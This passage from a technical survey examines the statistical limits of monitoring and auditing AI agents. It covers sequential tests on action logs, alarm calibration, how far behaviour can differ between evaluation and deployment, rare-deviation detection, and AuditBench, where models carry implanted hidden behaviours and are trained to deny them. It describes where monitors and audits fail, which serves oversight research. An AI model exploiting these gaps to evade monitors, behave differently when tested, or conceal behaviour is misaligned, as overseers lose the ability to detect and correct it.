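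The monitor replaces each pattern's probability with its observed frequency. Each frequency converges to the corresponding probability by the definition of ergodicity, so the estimate converges to the true distance. In practice, the monitor only needs to count patterns up to a length of about $\log n$, since longer ones rarely occur twice.

The estimate does not show whether the distance is exactly zero. An estimate of 0.01 may come from two processes that are 0.01 apart, or from a single process whose frequencies have not yet converged. Choosing between these explanations requires a limit on how slowly the frequencies converge.

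A monitor can avoid the problem by comparing distances. Suppose an operator has logs from two versions of an agent that are known to differ, and a third log from one of them. The monitor picks the version whose log is closer to the third. As all three logs grow, it makes only finitely many errors with probability 1, though nobody can say in advance when the last error will occur. Similarly, a monitor can locate a change in a log known to contain exactly one, but no general method can decide whether a log contains a change at all.

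### Testing against a known process

An operator who knows the reference process exactly can calculate how quickly its frequencies converge. For each log length, the monitor sets a threshold that a reference log's distance exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$, and it raises an alarm when the observed log's distance exceeds that threshold. The threshold shrinks towards zero as the log grows, while a deviating log's distance converges to a positive number, so the monitor eventually detects every stationary ergodic deviation.

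The limit on false alarms holds at every log length, so it is a finite-sample guarantee. The result on detecting deviations holds only asymptotically, and *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes* (2008) notes that its rate of convergence cannot be uniform over all possible deviations.

Looking only for large deviations would not help. Suppose an agent deviates 90% of the time and follows the reference policy the other 10%, alternating between the two in very long stretches. For any fixed log length, the stretches can be so long that nearly 10% of the agent's logs contain only reference behaviour. A monitor with a 5% false positive rate passes at least 95% of those, so it misses at least about 9.5% of the agent's logs. Ryabko uses this kind of process to prove that no log length makes both error rates small, even if the monitor only has to detect deviations within a small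 distance of one particular process.

### When a test with a fixed false positive rate exists

Ryabko (2009), in *A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes*, gives an exact condition for a set $H_0$ of acceptable processes. A test must keep its false positive rate at or below $\alpha$ at every length, and it must eventually detect every stationary ergodic process outside $H_0$ and go on doing so. Such a test exists if and only if

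$$W_\rho(H_0)=1\quad\text{for every }\rho\text{ in the closure of }H_0 .$$

The *closure* contains every process that members of $H_0$ can approximate arbitrarily well in distributional distance. $W_\rho$ is the probability distribution over ergodic processes given by the ergodic decomposition of $\rho$. The condition thus requires the ergodic parts of every process in the closure to be acceptable too.

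A set containing one known process meets the condition, because it equals its own closure. The set of all Markov processes with a memory of at most $k$ steps also meets it, as does the set of hidden Markov processes with at most $k$ states (in which the log shows only a possibly random signal of an underlying chain). A monitor can therefore test whether a log is consistent with a stated limit on memory, but not whether memory is finite with no limit stated, because finite-memory processes can approximate every stationary process.

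The email agent example shows why the condition fails for pairs of logs from the same process. As the chance of switching goes to zero, the pair approaches a limit with four ergodic components, and in two of them the logs come from different processes.

Ryabko emphasises that the criterion concerns what is possible in principle. The general test compares the log with every acceptable process, so an operator would still have to find an efficient version for any particular set of acceptable processes.

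### Are two logs independent?

An operator may also want to know whether two agents act independently. Yao (2026), in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable*, settled a question Ryabko had left open by proving that no test can correctly determine independence in the limit for all jointly stationary ergodic processes. If a test eventually detects every form of dependence, there are independent processes for which its false positive rate keeps returning to near 50% or higher as the logs grow.

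The proof uses logs that alternate between 0 and 1. Two logs that follow a shared clock are dependent. Two logs with separate clocks are independent, but if each clock skips a beat only once in a very long cycle, both logs usually alternate without interruption, and about half the time they are in step. For logs of 1,000 steps, cycles longer than 199,900 steps bring the chance that the logs alternate without interruption and in step to within one percentage point of one half. A test that detects the shared clock must then also raise an alarm on these independent logs. Yao places such patterns at ever rarer steps, so the problem recurs for every test as the logs grow.

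With this result, the known answers are as follows:

| Question about two logs | Guarantee | Independent steps | Markov chains | All stationary ergodic processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same process? | Fixed false positive rate | Test exists | No test | No test |
| Same process? | Correct in the limit | Test exists | Test exists | No test |
| Independent of each other? | Fixed false positive rate | Test exists | Test exists | No test |
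| Independent of each other? | Correct in the limit | Test exists | Test exists | No test |

"Correct in the limit" can mean that the probability of error goes to zero or, more strictly, that errors eventually stop. Yao (2026), in *Weak but Not Strong Asymptotic Testability*, constructs two sets of processes for which some test achieves the first but no test achieves the second. The negative answers in the last column hold under both meanings.

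### Applying the assumptions to AI agents

These theorems are about stochastic processes in general, and none of the works studies AI agents. The theorems apply to a particular agent only if it satisfies their assumptions.

A language model with fixed weights can process only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. If it only continued its own text, it would be a Markov chain whose state is the content of that window. If that chain were also ergodic, a test could determine whether two logs came from the same process, with an error probability that approaches zero as the logs grow. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000 tokens, there are $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible windows. No log could contain more than a negligible fraction of them, so the finite window gives an operator no useful guarantee.

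The window also does not limit an agent's memory if the agent saves notes to a file, because it can act on them months later. If two copies of the same agent have notes that name different preferred email programs, each will behave like the email agent that hardly ever switches. A monitor that sees only their actions may take them for different agents.

Accumulating notes can also break stationarity, because an agent with 1,000 notes may act differently from one with ten. This matters less if the agent's behaviour eventually settles, since most of Ryabko's positive results need only the pattern frequencies to converge. If a developer keeps training the model, the frequencies may never converge, in which case the distance estimates have no fixed value to approach. The impossibility remains without the stationarity assumption, because a procedure that worked for a wider class of processes would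 also work for the stationary ergodic ones within it.

An operator can avoid the problem by narrowing the class, for example with a justified upper limit on the mixing time. Alternatively, the operator can restart the agent many times with the same initial files and empty notes. If the restarts are independent, a permutation test on whole runs keeps its false positive rate with a finite number of runs, however long the memory within each. The test would miss a difference that takes longer than a run to appear, such as one that emerges only after months of accumulated notes.

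## A monitor built from past runs of a learned agent

Most of the tests for a single run use the probability the reference policy gives each action. When the agent is built on a language model, those probabilities are learned in training, and an operator without access to the model's weights has to estimate them from recorded runs.

The lower limits on error still hold for the agent's true behaviour. But the monitor's likelihood ratio now uses an estimate of that behaviour, so its stated false positive rate may be wrong.

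### When the reference is an estimate

In a sequential likelihood-ratio test, the expected factor for each call is exactly 1 under the reference policy, because the reference probabilities cancel. If the monitor divides by an estimate $\hat\pi_0$ instead of the true $\pi_0$, the expected factor is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\hat\pi_0(a)},$$

which can exceed 1. This is why the sequential test in the running example has a false positive rate of about 8% instead of 0.8% when it uses a share of 1% and the true share is 1.2%.

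Short logs produce larger errors than this. If the true share is 1%, a log of 1,000 calls has about a 22% chance of containing seven or fewer unusual ones. An operator who sees seven would estimate a share of 0.7%. If they set the alarm at 12 or more unusual calls in the next 1,000, they would calculate a false positive rate of about 5%, but the actual rate would be about 30%.

A safer monitor allows for every share of unusual calls that is plausible given the log. If 100 of 10,000 logged calls were unusual, the upper 95% confidence limit for the share is about 1.18%. The operator can treat all shares up to this limit as a composite null and test 2% against 1.18%. The false positive rate is then at most 1% unless the true share is above the limit, which happens for at most about one log in 20. The minimum expected detection time rises from 1,180 calls to about 1,930. A log ten times as long,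 with the same share of unusual calls, would reduce this to about 1,350.

### How small errors add up over a run

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the true and the estimated reference probabilities at any step, given the same history. Imagine the two policies acting side by side. One can coordinate their random choices so that, as long as their histories match, they pick different actions with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. They then match for an entire run of $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the distributions of the complete record satisfy

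$$\mathrm{TV}(R_0,\hat R_0)\;\le\;1-(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

An error of 0.001 per step can therefore grow to as much as 0.39 over 500 steps. An alarm is an event, so its true probability under the reference policy can exceed the calculated one by the same amount. A monitor with a calculated false positive rate of 1% could have a true rate of 40%.

The total variation distance over 500 calls reaches the full 0.39 when the reference policy has a 0.1% chance at each call of taking an action that the estimate treats as impossible. If the estimate instead puts the share of unusual calls at 1% when the true share is 1.1%, the error per call is still 0.001, but the distance is only about 0.09, because the counts under the two shares mostly overlap.

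The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the log's length, so more data reduces it slowly. Estimating a 1% share with an average error of 0.001 takes about 6,300 calls. For the worst-case bound to add at most one percentage point to the false positive rate over 500 steps, the error must be no more than 0.00002, which takes about 16 million calls. These call counts are for one type of situation. If the agent acts differently in each of 1,000 types, the log must contain the full count for every type.

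### Harmless actions missing from the log

Suppose the agent's normal behaviour includes exporting a document as a PDF in one call out of 1,000. A log of 1,000 calls then has a 37% chance of containing no exports. If the monitor uses the observed frequencies from such a log, it gives exports a reference probability of zero. The first export in a later run makes the likelihood ratio infinite for any alternative that allows exports, and the monitor raises an alarm. With such a log, this false alarm occurs in 39% of later runs of 500 calls.

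An operator can estimate how often new kinds of action will appear by counting the kinds that occur exactly once in the log. That count divided by the total number of logged calls is approximately the probability that the next call is of a kind not yet seen. I. J. Good published this rule in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If five of 10,000 logged calls are the only ones of their kind, the probability is about 0.05% per call, and a run of 500 calls has about a 22% chance of including at least one new kind of action.

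The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which gives every possible action some probability, even one that has not occurred. With 50 possible kinds of call and a log of 1,000 calls, adding half a count to each kind gives an unseen kind a probability of 0.5/1,025, or about 0.05%. If the alternative gives that kind a probability of 1%, one occurrence multiplies the product by about 20 instead of making it infinite, so a single export no longer reaches the threshold of 100. The guarantee is still not exact, because the smoothed probability is only half the true one and the expected factor under the reference policy is 1.01.

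Smoothing also weakens the evidence from actions that the reference policy never takes. If a deviating agent switches off the audit log in 1% of its calls, a monitor that assigns this action zero probability under the reference policy catches it after 100 calls on average. With the smoothed estimate, the average is at least about 220 calls. The operator cannot determine from past runs alone which actions are impossible, since 1,000 calls without an occurrence are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. An operator who knows from the agent's permissions that an action should never happen can leave its probability at zero.

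Adding half a count to every kind of action distorts the estimated probabilities more as the number of kinds grows. With 10,000 kinds and a log of 1,000 calls, it would give at least 75% of the probability to kinds that do not appear in the log, so the monitor would greatly underestimate how often the agent takes its ordinary actions. Grouping similar actions reduces this problem but hides changes within a group.

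### Calibrating the alarm on whole runs

An operator can avoid relying on the estimated probabilities by checking how high the monitor's evidence rises in past runs that should not raise an alarm. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for agents whose work is scored by a *verifier*, a model that estimates after each step how likely the run is to end in a correct answer. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, and an alarm means that it will probably fail.

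The method starts from past runs that someone has labelled as successful or unsuccessful, and splits them into two halves. On the first half, it trains a simple classifier for each step $t$, which takes all the verifier's scores so far and estimates the probability $g_t$ that the run will succeed. If $s$ is the share of successful runs, Bayes' theorem turns this estimate into a likelihood ratio:

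$$M_t=\frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the observed scores are about six times as likely in an unsuccessful run as in a successful one. The method needs no model of how the scores depend on each other, because the classifier takes the whole sequence as input.

If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would justify raising an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. The method instead uses the second half of the data to set the threshold. For each successful run in that half, it records the highest value that $M_t$ reaches. It sorts these maxima and picks one as the threshold, high enough that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of past runs, at most a share $\alpha$ of future successful runs will exceed it. The overall false positive rate is therefore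 at most $\alpha+\delta$.

This guarantee holds for any score, however poor. An inaccurate ratio makes the monitor miss more unsuccessful runs, but it does not raise the false positive rate. Each run contributes a single maximum, so correlation between its steps does no harm either. The successful runs do have to be independent draws from the same distribution as future ones, and there must be enough of them:

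$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs, and with exactly 59 the threshold is the highest maximum among them. For an overall limit of 1%, split as in the paper's experiments into 0.9% for $\alpha$ and 0.1% for $\delta$, it needs at least 765. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

A monitor can raise many false alarms even when its success probabilities are accurate. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier correctly assigns a success probability of 0.5% to 99% of runs and 50% to the rest. A monitor that stops every run with a success probability of 1% or less stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because about half of all successes come from the large group with a 0.5% chance.

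The experiments covered six sets of mathematical problems and questions, with three agents. In each of 50 random splits, the researchers used 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the results with a permitted false positive rate of 40% were as follows:

| Method | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
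| Verifier score, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio, Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |

The third row uses a randomised form of Ville's threshold that raises slightly more alarms at the last step. Its alarm rate exceeds the limit by one percentage point here, and also did so at some settings on three other datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated ratio. The calibrated threshold kept the rate within its limit on all six datasets. The second and fourth rows use the same kind of threshold, so the difference between their results comes from the ratio, which combines the scores of all steps.

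A false positive rate of 31% would be far too high for most security monitors. The six verifiers in these experiments were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. AUROC, a common measure of a score's quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

Monitoring for success also differs from monitoring for adherence to a reference policy. On one set of mathematical problems, the agent answered 57% correctly. A perfect monitor of success would flag the other 43% of runs, even though the agent behaved as it always does. It would also miss any deviation that still led to a correct answer. An operator could adapt the method by calibrating the threshold on all runs of the reference agent, both successful and failed. The same false positive guarantee would then apply.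 But the classifier would need examples of deviating runs, which an operator rarely has, and the detection rates above would no longer apply.

### Variation between training runs

The calibration above treats each run as one observation of a fixed agent. Sometimes the reference is broader, for example "any model that the developer trained according to its stated rules". Two such models can behave differently because they started from different random numbers or saw their training examples in a different order, so a log from one of them records only that model's behavior.

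*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), which tests a way to audit what data developers train on, shows how large this variation can be. In its scenario, a provider promises not to use its customers' documents in reinforcement learning. The auditor uploads documents that contain a distinctive marker and gives better ratings to answers that include an unusual string when the marker is present. If the provider trains on the documents, the model may learn to associate the marker with the string. The auditor then measures how much the marker raises the string's log-probability, averaged over many new documents, which requires a service that reports token probabilities.

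For each of two datasets, the researchers trained 50 compliant models without the documents and 50 violating models with them. Planted examples made up 1% of the training data. Each training run had its own random seed, division of the documents and choice of planted examples, and each model received one score. The table gives the results with 90% bootstrap intervals:

| Dataset | AUROC | Detection rate at a false positive rate of at most 10% |
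|---|---|---|
| RepliQA (questions about documents) | 0.756 (0.665–0.842) | 67% (33–77%) |
| QMSum (meeting summaries) | 0.762 (0.682–0.844) | 60% (43–71%) |

The average score of the violating models was about 0.08 nats on RepliQA and 0.12 on QMSum, compared with roughly zero when the auditor planted nothing. On RepliQA, the detection rate hardly changed as the permitted false positive rate rose from 1% to 10%. Chen and colleagues conclude that some violating models carry a strong signal while others are indistinguishable from compliant ones.

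More questions to the same model would not change this. If a model's score is an average over $m$ prompts, its variance across training runs is

$$\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\tau^2$ is the variance between the models' true averages. Only the second term shrinks as $m$ grows. As an illustration, take normally distributed scores, an average difference of 0.08 between the two groups, $\tau=0.08$ and $\sigma=0.8$. At a false positive rate of 10%, the audit detects 28% of violating models with 100 prompts and 39% with 10,000. No number of prompts would raise the detection rate further. (The real scores gave higher detection rates, so they do not follow this simple model.)

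The number of compliant training runs also limits how precisely an auditor can estimate the false positive rate. If five of 50 compliant models score above a threshold, the true rate could be between about 3% and 22%. The calibration rule of Sadhuka and colleagues also applies, with a trained model in place of a run. To keep the false positive rate at or below 10% with 95% confidence, an auditor with 50 compliant models would set the threshold at the second-highest compliant score. Chen and colleagues used the 90th percentile, which leaves about five scores above it. The stricter threshold would probably reduce detection only slightly on RepliQA, where the detection rate was nearly flat in this range.

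The 67% detection rate on RepliQA may rest on fewer models than the main text states. With 50 violating models, the rate could be 66% or 68% but not 67%. An appendix reports the same result for 30 models per group, where 20 detections would give 66.7%. The models were also small, with about two billion parameters or fewer, and the signal almost disappeared when planted examples made up only 0.1% of the training data.

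Training variation matters less to an operator checking whether a particular deployed model still behaves as it did last month, because that model is fixed and more runs of it improve the estimate of its behaviour. The variation becomes important when the developer retrains the model, because a monitor built from the old model's runs may flag the new model as deviating even if the retraining was legitimate.

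### What an update does to the reference

After an update to the model, its instructions or its tools, the old log describes the previous version of the agent. If the monitor keeps that log as its reference, it may raise a correct alarm that shows only that the update took effect. If it adopts the new behaviour as its reference immediately, it will treat any deviation introduced with the update as normal. The operator therefore has to assess the updated agent before using its runs as a new reference.

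Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, study how much of this assessment an old log can support. They replay each logged run under the changed system until that system takes a different action. The log shows what the changed system does up to that point, but anything after it requires new runs or assumptions. Given the same inputs and random seeds, the original model reproduced all 99 logged runs, while a newer model reproduced none. Changing only the numerical precision or the low-level software reduced the original model's count to at most two. These results show that replay cannot replace fresh runs, but they do not measure how far the behaviour moved, because exact reproduction is a stricter standard than having the same probabilities.

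The paper also derives a lower limit on the number of fresh runs. It concerns the rate of harm, which here means that the agent breaks a stated rule during a run, and not adherence to a reference policy. Suppose the operator will approve a change only if the harm rate is below a ceiling. Let $m$ be the share of runs whose outcome the log leaves open, $p$ the harm rate among them, and $\zeta$ the distance between the changed agent's overall harm rate and the ceiling. A restarted run may differ from a live one by up to $\gamma$ in total variation distance. If the operator approves an unsafe change with probability at most $a$ and a safe one with probability at least $1-b$, the expected number of fresh runs $K$ satisfies

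$$\mathbb{E}[K]\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-b,\,a)}{\mathrm{kl}(p,\,\bar p)},\qquad \bar p=p+\frac{\zeta}{m}-\gamma .$$

Here $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)$ is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities $x$ and $y$ of "yes". The bound comes from the same argument as the minimum detection time of a sequential test. The fresh runs must provide enough evidence to distinguish their actual harm rate $p$ from $\bar p$, the lowest rate they could have if the change were unsafe.

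With a true harm rate of 1%, both overall and among the open runs, and with $a$ and $b$ at 5%, the bound gives these minimum numbers:

| Change | Ceiling | Restart error $\gamma$ | Fresh runs needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, every run open | 2% | 0 | 850 |
| New model, every run open | 1.1% | 0 | 56,000 |
| New approval rule, 10% of runs open | 2% | 0 | 33 |
| New approval rule, 10% of runs open | 2% | 0.05 | 79 |

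The old log helps most when a change affects few runs, as with a rule that blocks certain actions and lets the agent try again. The last two rows assume that the operator knows exactly what share of runs the log settles and how many of those were harmful, and that restarted runs are faithful. An error of $\gamma$ in the restarted runs can shift the overall harm rate by $m\gamma$, so once $m\gamma$ reaches $\zeta$, no number of restarted runs is enough. In the last row, this happens at $\gamma=0.1$.

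Zhao and colleagues tested the approach on two such approval rules with a log of 7,200 runs. From the log alone, they could only narrow the harm rate to between 24.4% and 34.5% under the first rule and between 10.0% and 45.1% under the second. After they restarted the open runs from saved states, their estimates were 27.9% and 15.8%, compared with 28.8% and 16.5% in live tests. The restarts took 15% as many agent calls as the two live tests. In all four of the paper's comparisons of this kind, the live harm rate was higher than the estimate, by at most 0.8 percentage points. All the agents came from one family of models and worked in simulated environments, so the restart error could be larger elsewhere.

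Re-estimating a reference policy usually takes more data than re-estimating a harm rate, because the policy consists of many probabilities and a harm rate is a single number. Even calibrating a threshold with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5% takes 59 new reference runs after each update. Checking only that the new behaviour is close to the old may not save effort, because that is a tolerant test, which can need far more samples than an exact one.

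The monitor must also restart its running product with the new reference. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With monthly updates and a limit of 1% per version, the false positive rate over a year can reach about 11% if the versions' errors are independent. The operator can keep the yearly rate at 1% by dividing the 1% among the twelve versions. In the running example, this adds about 640 calls to each version's minimum detection time.

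## An audit that must speak for later behaviour

Operators often test an agent for a few days before release and then rely on the result for months. The audit therefore has to support a conclusion about future responses, some of them in situations the tests did not cover.

### Evidence comes only from situations where the policies differ

Suppose an audit consists of $n$ separate trials, each of which puts the agent in one randomly drawn situation and records its response. By the chain rule, only situations in which the two policies differ provide evidence. Let $s$ be the share of these informative situations, and let $D$ be the largest divergence between the two policies' responses in any of them. The audit contains $ns$ informative trials on average, so

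$$\mathrm{KL}(R_1\,\|\,R_0)\;\le\;n\,s\,D,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \alpha+\beta\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,e^{-nsD}.$$

Suppose the agent in the running example makes unusual calls 2% of the time instead of 1%, but only in a situation that arises once in 100,000 calls. An audit of 300,000 calls then contains about three informative ones, with a total divergence of 0.009 nats from reference to actual. Pinsker's inequality, the stronger bound for such small values, implies that the error rates of any monitor add up to at least 0.93.

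Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives the same product for models that learn from human preferences, where the feedback is biased in a small share of contexts. The learner can choose which of the randomly drawn contexts to ask about but cannot create new ones, so the bound does not limit an auditor who can construct situations. For such an auditor, $s$ is the share of trials that hit an informative situation, which may be much higher than the share in ordinary use.

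### Rare deviations

If the agent does something in the informative situations that the reference policy never does, $D$ is infinite and the bound above is empty. Even so, an auditor cannot notice the deviation without meeting one of these situations. All $n$ trials miss them with probability $(1-s)^n$, and the record is then equally likely under both policies, so

$$\alpha+\beta\;\ge\;(1-s)^n .$$

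*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that meeting at least one informative situation with probability $1-\eta$ takes about $\ln(1/\eta)/s$ random trials, where $s$ is the probability that a trial meets one. If the agent deviates in one of 100,000 situations, a 95% chance of meeting that situation takes about 300,000 trials. If it deviates only a tenth of the time the situation arises, a 95% chance of observing the deviation takes about three million.

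By the same calculation, an auditor who runs 10,000 random trials and finds no deviation can say with 95% confidence only that the agent deviates in fewer than about one in 3,300 situations. An agent that handles a million situations a day could still deviate about 300 times a day.

These figures assume that the trials come from the same mix of situations as later use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include little snow, although some owners will drive in snow on nearly every trip. Suppose the informative situations make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the tests and a larger share $\delta$ of later use, and that they raise the expected harm by $L$. From $m$ random test trials, any estimate of the harm rate in use has a worst-case expected error of at least

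$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

The proof compares two cars, one safe in snow and one not. If the tests contain no snow, both cars get the same estimate, although their true harm rates differ by $\delta L$. If snow occurs in an average of one in 100,000 tests and in 10% of later trips, and the unsafe car always causes harm in snow, then one of the cars has an expected error of at least 2.3 percentage points after 10,000 tests. This lower bound falls to about 0.1 points after 300,000 tests.

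Srivastava also proves a bound for auditors who choose each trial based on earlier results. In the worst case, the informative situations are scattered as if at random, so every choice hits one with probability $\varepsilon$ and searching does not help. The expected error this theorem guarantees is small, less than $\varepsilon/4$ (0.00025 percentage points in the example), because the deviation it considers is on average as rare in use as in tests. Real deviations often have more structure, such as a topic, a tool or a type of user, and an auditor who guesses the structure can do much better than chance. If one trial in 100 hits an informative situation, 300 trials are enough instead of 300,000.

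### Rare responses to a known prompt

A deviation can also be rare because the agent seldom produces it, even in a situation the auditor can create at will. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the same 313 harmful requests to five language models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

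Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore use *importance sampling*, in which the auditor samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often and then corrects for the alteration. If $p$ is the original model, $q$ the altered one and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

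Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 and the altered one with probability 1 in 10. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. Each is weighted by 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would produce 0.05 harmful ones on average. In the experiments, this method matched estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

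The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if the altered model strongly favours different harmful answers, a small sample will usually give too low an estimate. The auditor also needs access to the model's weights, or at least its probabilities.

Such an estimate applies only to one prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate to untested prompts from the highest probabilities among the tested ones. These grow predictably with the number of prompts, and the forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test. This extrapolation relies on later prompts resembling the tested ones, so it does not solve the problem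 of the car in the snow.

### What a finite evaluation cannot identify

More random trials will eventually reveal a deviation that is rare in the tests, but not one that never occurs in them. Santos-Grueiro (2026) states this limit as a theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes the agent in only a finite set of histories, that the policies under consideration may depend on cues correlated with being evaluated, and that at least two of these policies act identically in every evaluated history but differently in some others. Under these assumptions, no test based on behaviour in the evaluation can tell such policies apart.

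In the evaluated histories, both policies give the same responses with the same probabilities, so every possible record has the same probability under both, no matter how many times the evaluation is repeated.

Such a pair of policies need not involve any intent. In Santos-Grueiro's illustration, an agent must cross a bridge over lava in a grid world. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half the layouts in later use do. An agent that steers by the guardrails and one that recognises the lava both pass every test, but the first fails when the guardrails are missing.

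The result depends mainly on the third assumption. The theorem does not show that a particular agent has an undetectable counterpart among the policies its training could plausibly have produced. A developer with good evidence that the agent responds to lava rather than guardrails could rule out the first policy, but that evidence would have to come from outside this evaluation, for instance from new layouts or the agent's internal workings. Tests can still find failures and measure how often they occur in the tested situations, and Santos-Grueiro explicitly presents the result as a conditional limit rather than a universal impossibility.

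### How far behaviour can differ between tests and use

If an agent sees exactly the same things in tests and in use, it cannot behave differently in the two. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a bound. Let $R$ be the setting, test or use, each with probability one half, and let $Z$ be everything the agent observes before it acts. The *mutual information* $I(Z;R)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about the setting, from zero to $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats. The distributions of the agent's action in the two settings then satisfy

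$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{test}},P_{\text{use}})\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)} .$$

The agent's action depends on the setting only through $Z$, so by the data-processing inequality it carries at most $I(Z;R)$ nats of information about the setting. By Pinsker's inequality, this information is at least half the square of the total variation distance between the action's distributions in testing and in use. If $I(Z;R)$ is 0.005 nats, for example, the distance is at most 0.1, so an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tests would break it in at most 11% of comparable cases in use.

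This is only an upper limit, so a large $I(Z;R)$ does not imply a difference in behaviour. Above 0.5 nats, the bound allows any difference. $I(Z;R)$ can easily exceed this value because $Z$ includes the tasks themselves. If testers and customers ask for different things, the agent's observations reveal a great deal about the setting, whether or not its policy uses that information.

$I(Z;R)$ is also hard for an operator to measure. The guarantee requires an upper bound on it, but a classifier that succeeds in telling test records from real ones gives only a lower bound. If the classifier fails, $I(Z;R)$ could still be large, because a better classifier might succeed.

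A second paper by Santos-Grueiro, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), extends the bound to harm. If the loss from an action lies between 0 and $B$, the expected loss differs between tests and use by at most $B\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$. The paper lets the loss depend on the setting, but its proof works only if the same action causes the same loss in tests and in use. Deleting a file may do no harm in a disposable test environment but does harm when the file belongs to a customer, so the expected loss can differ widely even if the agent behaves identically. Santos-Grueiro notes that the result is not a safety guarantee.

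### AuditBench

An auditor who suspects a deviation can search for it instead of waiting for it to appear. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such searches work on 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others, such as giving nothing but positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, appear only in particular circumstances.

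The 56 models combine the 14 behaviours with four training methods. The researchers implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, using either supervised fine-tuning, with only examples of suitable answers, or KTO, which also used examples of answers to avoid.

The auditor was itself a language model agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of 13 configurations it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if another model judged that any of them described the implanted behaviour. Each configuration had 16 runs per target model. Average success rates for some of the configurations were as follows:

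| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues plain text outside any conversation. In user sampling, the target writes the user's message instead of the assistant's, and in prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the target's answer. A second model generated 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time for these three tools. Without this help, the tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the auditor seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never used it.

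Petri is an automated auditing program that tries out a fixed set of scenarios, and honesty steering changes the target's internal activations to make its answers more honest. Both sometimes distracted the auditor with false leads, but Petri's summaries helped with some behaviours. The auditor identified the target's tendency to agree with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 without the summaries to 37 with them.

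How a model was trained mattered as much as which tool the auditor used. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with synthetic documents and supervised fine-tuning, but in only 22.2% on those trained with example conversations and KTO. On this hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by no more than 2.1 percentage points. On the easiest group, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% of runs when it used text completion with generated prompts.

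AuditBench does not include random sampling as a comparison, but its results for one behaviour, special treatment of researchers at Anthropic, show how much a directed search can help. If one user in 100,000 were such a researcher, a random sample would need about 300,000 conversations to include one with 95% probability. With user sampling, the auditor identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, using batches of at most 100 prompts. Training had left a trace in these models, which tended to write messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. A deviation that arose in some other way might leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely.

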